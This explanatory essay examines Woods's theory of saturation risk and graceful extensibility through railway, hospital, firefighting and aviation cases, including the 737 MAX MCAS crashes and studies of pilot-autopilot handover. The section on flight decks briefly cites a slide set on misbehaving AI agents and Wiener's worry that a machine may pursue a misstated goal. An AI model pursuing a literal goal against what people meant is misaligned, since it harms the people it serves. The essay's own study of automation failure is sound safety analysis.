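That score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose a project that had already failed, and many of the patterns, such as poor coordination and too much optimism, would appear in most failed projects. One researcher did all the coding. They did not compare the theory with a rival theory, or the Fyra with a successful train. One of the 21 matches is the pattern that units risk saturation and that staying in control means managing this risk. But according to the notes beside it, the railways practised traditional risk management, which did not reflect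 the risk of saturation as Woods proposes it.

The three patterns that did not match matter more, because they set Woods's theory apart from general advice about planning and teamwork. Moerman and colleagues found no sign in the project's records that people tracked capacity for manoeuvre, that risk depended on how much of it was left, or that base capacity was distinct from extended capacity. They explain the first result by saying that nobody yet has a way to measure capacity for manoeuvre, and they recommend that organisations adopt it as a performance indicator.

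Without such a measure, the theory can be circular. Woods defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation, and graceful extensibility as the opposite of brittleness. Saying after a collapse that the system "lacked graceful extensibility" therefore adds nothing to the fact that it collapsed. Avoiding this circularity requires estimating each unit's remaining capacity beforehand and checking whether the units with the least capacity fail first when something unexpected happens. This is easy in the invented examples, where the arrival rate, growth and delay are all known, but for a railway someone would first have to work out what to count.

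## Hospitals and fire crews: acting before capacity runs out

Intensive care staff can count their free beds, whereas the Dutch and Belgian railways had no way to measure how much capacity for manoeuvre they had left. In *Being bumpable* (2006), the physician Richard Cook studied the demands on the staff's judgment when few or no beds are free. Woods cites the study among the field evidence of how people adapt to surprises. Much of that evidence comes from hospitals, which run short of room so often that researchers can wait for it to happen.

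### Which patient could move?

Staff call a patient "bumpable" if they could move that patient to a less intensive ward when someone sicker needs the bed. In *Colliding Dilemmas*, Stephens, Woods and colleagues describe a "bedmeister" whose critical functions include working out in advance which patients are bumpable. A unit with no empty beds still has some capacity for manoeuvre if two of its patients are bumpable, but it has none if every patient needs a ventilator.

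When an intensive care unit has a free bed, a doctor who gets a call about a new patient mainly has to decide whether that patient needs intensive care. When the unit is full, the doctor also has to decide which current patient could leave, perhaps before recovering fully, whether a ward has room for that patient, and whether to delay an operation because the surgical patient will need a bed afterwards. The doctor then has to weigh one patient's risk against another's at the unit's busiest moment. A bedmeister who settles some of these questions in the morning does part of the work at a quieter time.

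Some hospitals write such foresight into rules. *Where the rubber meets the road* describes a plan for an intensive care unit in regional Australia, where cancelling operations at short notice had caused distrust between the surgeons and the unit. At "green", the unit is comfortable and may accept extra planned operations. At "amber", staff expect the next 24 hours of admissions and discharges to leave the unit full. At "red", the unit has no capacity left and the hospital cancels planned operations. The amber level is close to a practical measure of Woods's risk of saturation.

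Intensive care units are often nearly full. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes* covers 70,133 admissions through the emergency departments of 15 Californian hospitals. A third of the patients arrived when more than 90 percent of intensive care beds were occupied.

Cook's study belongs to a tradition of watching people at work. Woods and Hollnagel, whose book includes the study, argue that asking people about their work is not enough, because what they say they do usually differs from what observers see. Practitioners may also find their own adaptations too ordinary to mention. Woods and Hollnagel recommend studying moments when resources are about to run out, because adaptations are easiest to see then. But a researcher who focuses on crowded days learns much more about how staff cope with crowding than about how often they have to. To show that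 tracking which patients are bumpable helps patients, researchers would need to compare units that do it with units that do not.

### From stretching to reorganising

An emergency department has less control over who comes in. Robert Wears, an emergency physician, worked with Woods and two others on a 2008 study of how such departments adapt as patient loads change, up to a mass-casualty event. Woods cites this adaptation as an example of graceful extensibility, in which a department near its limits shifts to other resources, relationships and priorities.

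Stephens and colleagues explain the shift with an analogy from materials science. A metal bar under a growing load stretches in a regular way up to a certain point, then behaves differently. Similarly, a department can absorb extra patients for a while by working harder within its usual arrangements, but after that it has to reorganise or risk failure. Many departments prepare on ordinary days by putting some patients in beds and others in chairs, so that in a surge they can quickly shift resources to the patients in beds.

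Disaster planners have their own names for these steps. At "conventional" capacity, a hospital uses its space, staff and supplies as it does every day. At "contingency" capacity, it uses them in unusual ways, with little effect on care. At "crisis" capacity, care falls below the usual standard but is the best the hospital can give with the resources it has.

Smaller adjustments happen all the time. Morrison's *Dynamics of How Adaptive Practices Bring Resilience to Emergency Departments* reports first-hand observations of resident physicians, who regularly improvised when they faced several acute patients at once. Observers can record how a department changed its work, but they need a simulation to compare the same situation with and without the change. Morrison and Wears, in *Emergency Department Crowding*, built a simplified model of patient flow and found that a department became more resilient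 when bed limits were looser or staff could cope better with the load. The model contains only the causes its builders put in, so it shows that these two remedies could work, but not how much either would help in a real hospital.

### Protecting one unit at another's expense

Emergency departments often hold patients who have finished treatment there and are waiting for a bed elsewhere in the hospital, a practice called "boarding". Stephens and colleagues describe a case in which the intensive care unit delayed or refused patients from the emergency department until emergency staff had completed tasks such as laboratory tests or intensive treatments. A hospital rule that required one nurse for every intensive care patient may have encouraged this. The delay kept the unit's beds and nurses free, but each waiting patient took up a bed and a nurse's time in the emergency department. Other research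 has found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer to intensive care is late.

Stephens and colleagues call such a move a *defensive* strategy, because one unit protects its own margin by restricting another unit or using up that unit's margin. Wards do this when they "hide" a bed by reserving it before they need it, and emergency departments do it when they divert ambulances to neighbouring hospitals. One emergency department retaliated against slow wards by moving admitted patients into the wards' hallways without asking.

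A unit can also use an *autonomous* strategy, reorganising only its own work. One emergency department, faced with long waits for psychiatric beds, set up an area where a single nurse could watch up to six psychiatric patients. In a *cooperative* strategy, units share capacity. Another emergency department gave up one of its five treatment areas for boarding, and the wards agreed to staff it with their nurses. The emergency department got its staff back, and the wards avoided a sudden shortage of beds.

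Units cooperate less than they could because cooperation takes time to arrange, and because a unit may control a decision without being responsible for its results. If the intensive care unit decides when a patient moves but the emergency department is responsible for the patient's care, the intensive care unit has little reason to hurry. Woods, Stephens and Emily Patterson returned to boarding in a 2015 study, and Woods cites it as an example of units controlling their own risk of saturation even when this restricts other parts of the hospital. ACEP Now's *When the Waiting Room Becomes the Entire Emergency Department* also presents boarding as a sign of pressure on the whole hospital that becomes visible in the emergency department.

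Stephens and colleagues drew the three strategies from observations of emergency departments and their dealings with other units. They did not count how often each strategy occurred or measure anyone's margin before and after. They also inferred motives. When an intensive care unit waits for a test result, its staff may be guarding their beds, or they may want to know what is wrong with the patient. Defensive moves are not always harmful. One study found no worse outcomes among patients whom an emergency department had moved into ward hallways, perhaps because several wards with one extra patient each cope better than one department with them all. Stephens and colleagues leave open whether some defensive strategies help the whole hospital.

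### The night of the Formosa Fun Coast explosion

Woods told No Way Out about a disaster that burned "just under 500" people and overwhelmed every hospital that received them. He did not name it, but the number and his publications suggest he meant the explosion at the Formosa Fun Coast water park in New Taipei City, Taiwan, on June 27, 2015. *Could we employ the queueing theory to improve efficiency*, a medical report from a 3,700-bed hospital that took 49 of the severely burned, puts the total at 499 casualties.

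Cornstarch powder exploded at a party in the park at 8:32 p.m. The victims, many in swimwear, were on average 23 years old and had burns over 44 percent of their skin. Within six hours they had reached 36 hospitals. Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care*, studied four of these hospitals. They interviewed 34 people and used admission logs to reconstruct how many patients each emergency department held through the night.

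| Hospital | First burn victim | Burn victims received | Patients already present | Peak number present | Time above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial | 9:07 p.m. | 60 | 43 | 88 | 5 hours |
| Taipei | 10:04 p.m. | 30 | 17 | 35 | 3 hours |
| Wan Fang | 11:35 p.m. | 15 | 26 | 37 | 1.5 hours |
| Shuang Ho | 10:17 p.m. | 13 | 27 | 35 | 0.5 hours |

Mackay Memorial, the closest hospital to the park, had 32 emergency beds and was already over capacity. Its first seven burn victims arrived before any clear news of the disaster. Staff kept looking for space and moving patients a few at a time until the department was nearly gridlocked. About 50 minutes after the first victims arrived, a manager from the hospital's network came and rearranged the floor, after which order returned.

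Chuang, Woods and colleagues studied Taipei Hospital first, in *Coping With a Mass Casualty* (2019), using 11 interviews and the hospital's records. The hospital had no burn specialists and had never handled a disaster with more than 15 patients. Its vice-president saw an early news report while he was away and called in the emergency and surgical managers before the authorities contacted them. The hospital still ran out of emergency space, intensive care beds and critical materials, and its clinicians came close to their limit. The study credits anticipation and coordination between units for the hospital's ability to adapt.

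The pharmacy's response is Woods's example of changed priorities. On an ordinary day, he told No Way Out, a department enters its order in the computer system and might wait three or four hours. On the night of the disaster, pharmacy staff realised the emergency room would soon run out of supplies, so they sent more at once and filled in the records afterwards. The 2021 study reports the same behaviour, though it does not single out the pharmacy. Staff bypassed normal inventory procedures, even for controlled drugs, and put off medical documentation.

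Stock records exist to prevent theft and error, and a hospital can repair them the next day, when it would be too late to undo the harm from an untreated burn. But dropping the paperwork also left the hospitals with duplicate or missing patient identities and an incomplete list of casualties. A missing identity could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug, so some records are worth keeping even in a crisis.

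*Challenges of the management of mass casualty* describes a hospital in Jos, Nigeria, whose emergency room and wards ran out of sterile dressings during violence in the city in 2001, while its main store held enough for 90 days. The only person with authority to release them was at home and could not travel safely. The Taiwanese hospitals had an advantage over the one in Jos because the people who were there could break the rules.

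The hospitals' plans for outside help worked less well. Woods points out that each hospital planned to borrow supplies from others, but all of them needed the same things on the same night. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare says that it promptly called the health departments of four cities and counties, along with their hospitals, burn units and intensive care units. Any neighbour that might have lent a bed was therefore preparing for its own share of the victims. The four hospitals in the study had 202 intensive care beds in total. At their average occupancy, about 14 would have been free, but the hospitals received 118 burn victims.

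Some hospitals that asked early got outside help. Taipei Hospital received burn supplies from allied hospitals in the first stage of the response. At Mackay Memorial, a young doctor from outside the emergency department foresaw that the wards would run out of burn ointment and ordered an urgent delivery from suppliers, and the wards did not run short. When hospitals draw on the same reserve, one that orders early can leave less for the others.

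Anticipation can also be wrong. The authorities told Wan Fang Hospital to expect a large number of mildly burned patients by bus, so the hospital turned its lobby into a treatment area. Fewer patients came than expected, they arrived by ambulance, and some were severely burned. Staff moved the mild cases back into the emergency department. This was easy to do, so the mistake had little effect.

Chuang and colleagues found that most of the adaptations came from individual initiative and few from practised plans. Fifteen of the 499 victims died, a low rate for so many severe burns, but the study cannot show that improvising was the reason. The victims were young, which improves the odds of surviving a burn, and they went on to weeks of treatment that the study did not examine. The research also began about eighteen months after the event, by which time people could have come to remember it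 as more orderly than it was. Shuang Ho Hospital kept to more of the standard procedures and recovered quickly, but it had the most space and the fewest victims of the four hospitals, so its recovery does not show whether procedure or improvisation works better.

### Why fire crews call for help early

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* uses urban firefighting to illustrate the patterns of breakdown. Lag matters a great deal in firefighting because a fire keeps growing while the next engine is on its way.

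Suppose the crew on the scene can control a fire up to a certain size, the fire doubles in size every four minutes, and a second engine needs eight minutes to arrive. The fire will double twice during the drive. For help to arrive just as the fire reaches the crew's limit, the commander has to call when it is a quarter of that size. If L is the travel time and D the doubling time, the right moment to call is when the fire has reached

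2^(−L/D)

of the crew's limit. Every extra four minutes of travel halves that threshold. A commander who waits until the crew has reached its limit will be facing a fire four times that size when the second engine pulls up.

A crew working at a quarter of its limit appears to be controlling the fire, and usually is. The commander can be certain that the crew needs help only once it has started losing control of the fire, and help is then still eight minutes away. Fire services can accept some unnecessary calls because an engine that isn't needed can turn back, though its own district has less cover while it is away.

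A commander also keeps a crew in reserve at the fire, because even an early call for help cannot cover an event that needs a response within seconds, such as a collapsed staircase or a trapped firefighter. If every crew is already on a hose, the commander can respond only by taking one away from part of the fire, which then starts to grow again. Woods told No Way Out that an army's reserve should consist of strong units, because it goes in where the line has broken. An organisation that saves money by filling its reserve with whoever is least useful elsewhere will have to rely on those people in an emergency.

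Woods and Branlat chose their cases to illustrate each pattern of breakdown. The cases make the mechanism believable, but they do not show how often early calls for help prove unnecessary, or how many crews waited and managed well. A fire service would need both figures to decide how early its commanders should call.

### What an empty bed is worth

Idle reserves are expensive, and some evidence suggests that hospitals could manage with fewer. *Outcomes among patients discharged from busy intensive care units* (2013), a study led by Jason Wagner of the University of Pennsylvania, compared patients who left intensive care on days of low and high strain. Stays in intensive care were 6.3 hours shorter at the high end of the strain range than at the low end, and the odds of readmission to intensive care were 1 percent higher. The study found no increase in deaths or in total time in hospital.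 Penn Medicine concluded that the United States could conceivably manage with fewer intensive care beds if crowding only cuts low-value care near the end of a stay.

That study followed patients who had already got a bed, and findings from the rest of the hospital are less reassuring. Town, Churpek and colleagues compared the number of free intensive care beds with events on the wards in each 12-hour shift between 2009 and 2011. Relias Media's *Reduced ICU Bed Availability is Associated with Worse Outcomes* reports that each one-bed drop in availability was associated with 6 percent higher odds of readmission to intensive care. In the medical intensive care unit, each one-bed drop was also associated with 25 percent higher odds of a cardiac arrest on the wards, but the association with cardiac arrests was not statistically significant for all intensive care beds together.

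Cardiac arrests on the wards were rare, at 2.63 per 10,000 patient-shifts (one patient in hospital for one shift). If the 25 percent increase applied to that whole rate, losing one free bed would mean less than one extra arrest per 10,000 patient-shifts. A hospital could reasonably ask whether keeping a bed empty is the best way to prevent that arrest.

Scarcity also affects what doctors decide. Relias Media's *ICU Bed Availability Appears to Influence Goals of Care* describes a study in which patients were more likely to have their goals of care (the aims of their treatment) changed when intensive care beds were scarce. Deaths in hospital did not differ. Doctors may have spared patients futile treatment, or the shortage may have influenced decisions that should have depended on the patient. All of these studies are observational, and busy days may differ from quiet ones in ways the researchers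 could not measure.

The worth of a spare bed depends on how many a unit already has. Suppose patients arrive at random, in numbers that would fill eight beds on average, and go elsewhere if the unit is full. The Danish engineer Agner Erlang solved the equivalent problem for telephone lines in 1917. With n beds and an average demand for a beds, the share of patients whom the unit turns away is

B = (aⁿ / n!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ/n!).

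The unit turns away 12 percent of its patients with 10 beds, 5 percent with 12 and 2 percent with 14. The first two extra beds reduce the share turned away by 7 percentage points and the next two by 3, while average occupancy falls from 70 percent with 10 beds to 56 percent with 14. The efficiency objection therefore gets stronger as the reserve grows, and a unit with plenty of free beds has little reason to add more.

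Neighbouring units can get some of the same protection without new beds. If two such 10-bed units lend each other beds freely, they work like a single unit with 20 beds and a demand for 16, and the share of patients they turn away falls from 12 percent to about 6 percent. Each unit would need one or two more beds to do as well alone. Lending works because the two units are seldom full at the same time, so it fails in a disaster that fills both.

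Lending also depends on *reciprocity*, the expectation that a unit that gives up some of its margin today will get help when it needs it. A ward that lends its last free bed and gets nothing back will soon start hiding beds. Woods and Stephens both draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources. Stephens and colleagues adopt her idea of spreading authority over several centres, so that units settle most exchanges among themselves while managers above them watch for hoarding. They warn that such monitoring can tempt units to game the system.

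Reserve capacity can do useful work until an emergency requires it. A bumpable patient receives care in a bed that staff could free within hours, and a surgical nurse who has learned to dress burns works in surgery the rest of the time. In *Minding the Gaps*, Nemeth, Wears and colleagues argue that an organisation should weigh safety and productivity together when it decides where to invest, which favours this dual-purpose capacity. Its weakness is that it often relies on people working beyond their normal hours. The Taiwanese emergency departments had to do this for five hours at most. Chuang and colleagues warn that in a longer emergency, such as the aftermath of an earthquake, the hospitals might have lost some of their clinicians to the strain.

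## Flight decks: automation that acts on a wrong picture of the world

The Taiwanese pharmacy staff set their rules aside because they could see that the night was not ordinary. An automated system can do that only if its designers foresaw the need. Suppose a garden sprinkler's moisture probe is under a porch roof. In a rainstorm the soil around the probe stays dry, so the sprinkler waters a lawn that is already flooded. No part has broken, and watering would be right if the lawn were as dry as the soil around the probe.

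Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, and Woods wrote about such machines in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a December 2024 article in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making. They call a machine *literal-minded* if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the actual world. Such a machine does what would be right if its model were accurate, which may cause harm when the model is wrong.

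How much harm a machine does when it acts on a wrong picture depends partly on its autonomy and authority. *Autonomy* is how much a machine does without instructions from a person. *Authority* is how much its actions can change, including how far they can override what people are doing. The sprinkler has a good deal of autonomy but little authority, since at worst it can overwater some grass. *Silence* affects whether anyone steps in, because a silent machine gives people little sign of what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a flight crew should ideally be able to see: the automation's target, whether it is close to a limit, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene.

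The slide set *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) traces the warning to 1950 and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener is also known for a related worry, that a machine may pursue exactly the goal people gave it when they meant something else. A badly stated goal needs a better instruction, but the sprinkler's instruction is already correct, so it needs a second source of evidence about the lawn instead.

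Woods argues that automated systems will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that greater capability makes the consequences larger. The first claim follows if no model covers every situation, which is also an assumption of his theory of graceful extensibility. The second is plausible for any single error, but total harm also depends on how often errors occur. If a new system does twice as much harm per error but makes a tenth as many errors, total harm falls by 80 percent.

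### The two 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make it handle more like the older models. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the angle rose too high, MCAS tilted the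 stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. Technicians had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before the crash, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. Lowering the nose would have been correct if the wing had been about to stall, but the aircraft was climbing normally.

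MCAS could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, although Boeing's early design had allowed only 0.6 degrees. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch if the sensor still read high. On earlier 737s, pilots could halt a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that protection.

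Repeated activation mattered because the errors left by partial corrections add up. If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5, each cycle leaves it one degree further out of position. The pilot responds every time but still falls further behind, which is decompensation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than twenty times. The captain usually reversed the movement in full. He then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about eleven minutes after take-off.

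The same false reading set off other alerts. The captain's column shook continuously to warn of a stall. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to correct their airspeed and altitude figures, so the left and right instruments showed different values for both, and each mismatch triggered its own warning. The pilots had to work out which symptom was the urgent one. The stabiliser moved, stopped and moved again, which did not look much like the continuous runaway they had trained for.

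A different crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They cut the electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta with the control column shaking. Their logbook entry did not mention the shaking column or the switches they had used, so the next crew did not know how they had dealt with the fault.

The Ethiopian pilots flew after Boeing had told airlines about the danger, and they too cut the electric power to the stabiliser. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was going so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The flight data suggest that they switched the power back on, after which MCAS acted one last time. The recording ended less than four minutes after MCAS first acted. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The American and French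 investigators agreed that it was central but objected that the report included too little about the crew's handling of speed and thrust.

The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the failed sensor or the alerts it would trigger. The pilots in those tests therefore had an easier problem than the crews of the two flights. The majority staff of the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that official guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

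Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but on most aircraft the alert did not work because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024), a paper on measuring automation failure, attributes the crews' lack of knowledge to poor documentation and training, and counts the missing displays as a crucial factor.

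### What the reports found about Boeing, and how Woods would read it

Woods explains engineering failures largely by how organisations trade speed against foresight. His slides contrast the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" with proactive safety, which aims to see how risks are changing before anyone gets hurt. This explanation, applied to Boeing, is the same as his diagnosis of NASA before the Columbia accident.

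Some of the House committee's evidence fits that diagnosis. Boeing was competing with a new version of Airbus's A320 and wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen fatal accidents over its lifetime. The MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready.

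The crash investigators, however, found a wider range of causes. The Indonesian committee listed nine contributing factors, including a sensor that a repair shop had calibrated badly and an incomplete logbook entry, neither of which had much to do with Boeing's schedule. The promise to Southwest shows that Boeing had a motive to keep training short, but not that an engineer with more time would have connected MCAS to the second sensor.

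When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acted only once for each high reading, and the pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Boeing also made the alert for sensor disagreement standard. None of these changes required Boeing to know why a sensor might fail.

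### How automated systems hide and spread one another's faults

When two sensors disagree, the crew knows that one is wrong but still has to find out which one, and what else depends on it. Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University examined this kind of work in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), a re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Woods's slides describe their method as process tracing centred on the automation. The researchers followed each event through time and asked what the automated systems did, how the actual situation came to differ from the ones the automation and the crew were each responding to, and how anyone resolved the difference. Because the set includes incidents as well as accidents, they could also look for ways in which automation had helped.

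Woods reports six main findings, which in simpler words are:

1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew's work and with one another.
2. Systems meant to catch failures can themselves fail, either by missing a problem or by raising a false alarm.
3. Connections between systems can spread a failure and create new kinds of failure.
4. As automation gets more complex, crews can find its misbehaviour harder to diagnose.
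5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation in the right configuration when events move fast.
6. Time limits what crews can do, and misbehaving automation can leave them with less of it.

Part of the first finding is that one automated system can compensate for another's fault and so carry the aircraft into a state that is harder to recover from. A Turkish Airlines 737 crashed this way near Amsterdam on February 25, 2009. The Dutch Safety Board found that the left-hand radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still at nearly 2,000 feet. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it is designed to do just before touchdown. The autopilot used the right-hand altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose.

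For a while the path looked right, but the aircraft was losing speed. Because the crew had started the final descent from too high, they expected low power and did not find the idle engines odd. The stall warning came about 460 feet above the ground. Nine people died. Each automatic system worked correctly for the height reading it received, but the system with the better reading hid the effects of the other's bad reading until little time remained.

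The third finding covers links between systems that inform the crew and systems that move the aircraft. On the MAX, for example, one sensor fed both the captain's instruments and MCAS. Rayo and colleagues also found that a hidden connection can make supposedly independent backups fail together.

Voting between sensors can fail when most of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2014 a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about the same value. The flight computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the correct one. Near 31,000 feet they wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, and it lost about 4,000 feet. According to German investigators, the crew held the nose up by hand, discussed the fault with engineers on the ground, and switched off some of the air-data units,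 which disabled the automatic stall protection. They landed safely in Munich.

Lufthansa's crew resolved the misbehaviour by reconfiguring the automation, which Rayo and colleagues regard as a central part of the pilots' role. Reconfiguring can also cause problems if the crew does not know what else it will affect. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* describes a captain who tried to stop a series of spurious warnings by resetting a flight computer in the air, which disconnected the autopilot and other critical systems. The automation had not failed directly, but the captain did not understand what the reset would do.

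Almost every finding is a claim that something can happen, and one good case is enough to support such a claim. Eighteen cases are therefore plenty, but they do not show how often automation hides a fault or whether more complex flight decks have more of these events per flight. A designer could use the list to decide what to test, but an airline choosing between two aircraft would need those rates.

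### Taking over while there is still room to act

The fifth finding includes transfers of control that are "bumpy, large, and late". An autopilot can cause one by silently compensating for a growing problem and returning control only when it can no longer compensate. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost thrust on one of its four engines high over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further. When the captain switched it off to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Everyone survived. U.S. investigators put most of the blame on the captain, who had relied on the autopilot and had not watched what the aircraft was doing.

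People also need time to take over from automation. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* includes the question of how long a pilot needs to "warm up" when going from watching to flying. At a 2012 Flight Safety Foundation forum where Woods spoke, an audience member complained that the industry expects pilots to rescue a malfunctioning aircraft by hand but normally has them use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. People outside aviation also worry that operators will lose the skills they need when automation fails.

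In 2016 Amir Farjadian, Anuradha Annaswamy and Woods proposed that the pilot should take over on a signal from the aircraft's remaining capacity for manoeuvre. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, tested this design and a later one with people at a simulator. An aircraft suits the idea because its capacity is easy to define. An *actuator*, the device that moves a control surface, can move only so far. If u is the current command to the actuator and u_max is its limit, the unused share is

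c = 1 − |u| / u_max.

When the autopilot commands 2.4 against a limit of 3, it has 20 percent of its range left, so c is 0.2. At a command of 3, the actuator is saturated and c is zero.

The trigger for the handover uses the speed at which c changes. The researchers first run normal simulated flights and record the mean m and the standard deviation s of that speed, the latter being a measure of how much it usually varies. They then calculate

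F = (rate of change of c − m) / 3s,

smooth the result, and signal a takeover when F reaches 1 in either direction. In one set of tests m was 0.028 and s was 0.038. Leaving out the smoothing, the alarm would sound if c fell by more than about 0.09 a second or rose by more than about 0.14. The trigger therefore detects unusual change, and would miss a slow, steady loss of capacity like the one on the China Airlines flight.

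Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, tried the first design on a laptop with a joystick. The task was to keep a ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a moving circle. An autopilot did this until a severe fault changed how the aircraft responded, and a sound then signaled the participant to take over. Each participant did the test with three alert times.

| Condition | Alert after the fault | Tracking error | Rise in error around the fault | Capacity score |
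|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone (simulated) | none | 478 | not given | 8.92 |
| Late alert | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |
| Immediate alert | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| Capacity-based alert | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |

Lower errors are better, and a higher capacity score means more remaining capacity. The capacity-based alert did best of the three handovers on every measure, though Eraslan and colleagues do not consider its small lead over the immediate alert in tracking error significant. They conclude that a pilot should not take over too late but may not need to take over immediately.

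The study measures how smooth the transfer was by the rise in error from the ten seconds before the fault to the ten seconds after it. People in the late condition took control 6.6 seconds after the fault on average, so the failing autopilot was flying for most of their ten seconds. The figure of 216 therefore reflects the delay more than any disruption at the handover. In a second test, with a milder fault and only three participants, the late takeover came after the ten seconds had ended, and the three conditions scored about the same.

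The capacity column shows why capacity for manoeuvre is a poor performance target when used alone. The autopilot on its own had the highest score and the worst tracking. It had plenty of capacity left because it was not using its controls effectively. A hospital could get a similar result by keeping beds empty while patients waited outside. A capacity target therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the work is getting done.

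In the second design the autopilot keeps flying and the person adjusts how close it may go to its limits. The top quarter of the actuator's range becomes a buffer. If the autopilot wants a command a that lies above the buffer's lower edge b, the system sends

u = (a + μb) / (1 + μ),

where the person chooses μ. Take a limit of 3, so that b is 2.25, and a desired command of 2.9. With μ at zero the autopilot gets its 2.9 and has 3 percent of its capacity left. Setting μ to 1 reduces the command to about 2.6 and leaves 14 percent, and setting it to 20 leaves 24 percent. In return the aircraft follows its planned course less closely for a time. This is a sacrifice judgment that a pilot can make by moving a lever.

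Ten of the same participants used this design on a simulated F-16 fighter. Two faults cut the effectiveness of its control surfaces, first to 20 percent and then to 15. The capacity score was 1.16 when the participants chose μ, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. Two of those autopilots failed to cope with the second fault.

The participants had a good deal of help from practising with the best settings for each severity of fault and from a screen that colour-coded each fault by severity. The comparison was also uneven because the autopilot with a fixed μ used a value of 50, while people could choose only from 1 to 20. Eraslan and colleagues call their results a first step and ask for studies with more pilots and realistic simulators.

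Neither design would have alerted the Lion Air crew to the faulty sensor. A capacity display might have shown that the stabiliser was using up their room to manoeuvre, but they could already feel the nose getting heavier. They needed to know why, and Boeing's comparison of the two sensors addresses that more directly.

### The flights that ended well

Airlines have become much safer over the decades in which they automated their flight decks. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* counts 2,230 deaths in 41 fatal accidents in 1985. In 2025 there were 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the rate at one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of about 38 percent. The comparison is not evidence about the MAX, because those periods leave out 2017 to 2020, when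 both MAX crashes happened. Two more accidents among tens of millions of flights a year would not reverse the overall trend.

A single year's accident figures are weak evidence about safety. Mexico Business News' *Commercial Aviation Grew Safer Despite Higher Fatalities in 2025* reports figures from the United Nations' aviation agency showing that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. The crash of one large aircraft can greatly change a year's death toll. Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025* uses a ten-year moving average for this reason.

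It is harder to say how much of the improvement is due to automation. Airbus' *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) credits technology and a positive safety culture, but Airbus has a commercial interest in crediting technology it sells. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved in the same decades. The record does rule out a simple reading of Dekker and Woods, that giving machines more authority increases deaths overall, but their argument can still apply to the accidents that remain.

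*A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) tried to measure automation's part in accidents more directly, using U.S. records from 1983 to 1999. It found that mechanical problems contributed significantly, in the statistical sense, to the number of accidents, but automation problems did not. However, the published test appears to use only sixteen yearly totals, too few to detect a modest effect. The records also end long before MCAS existed.

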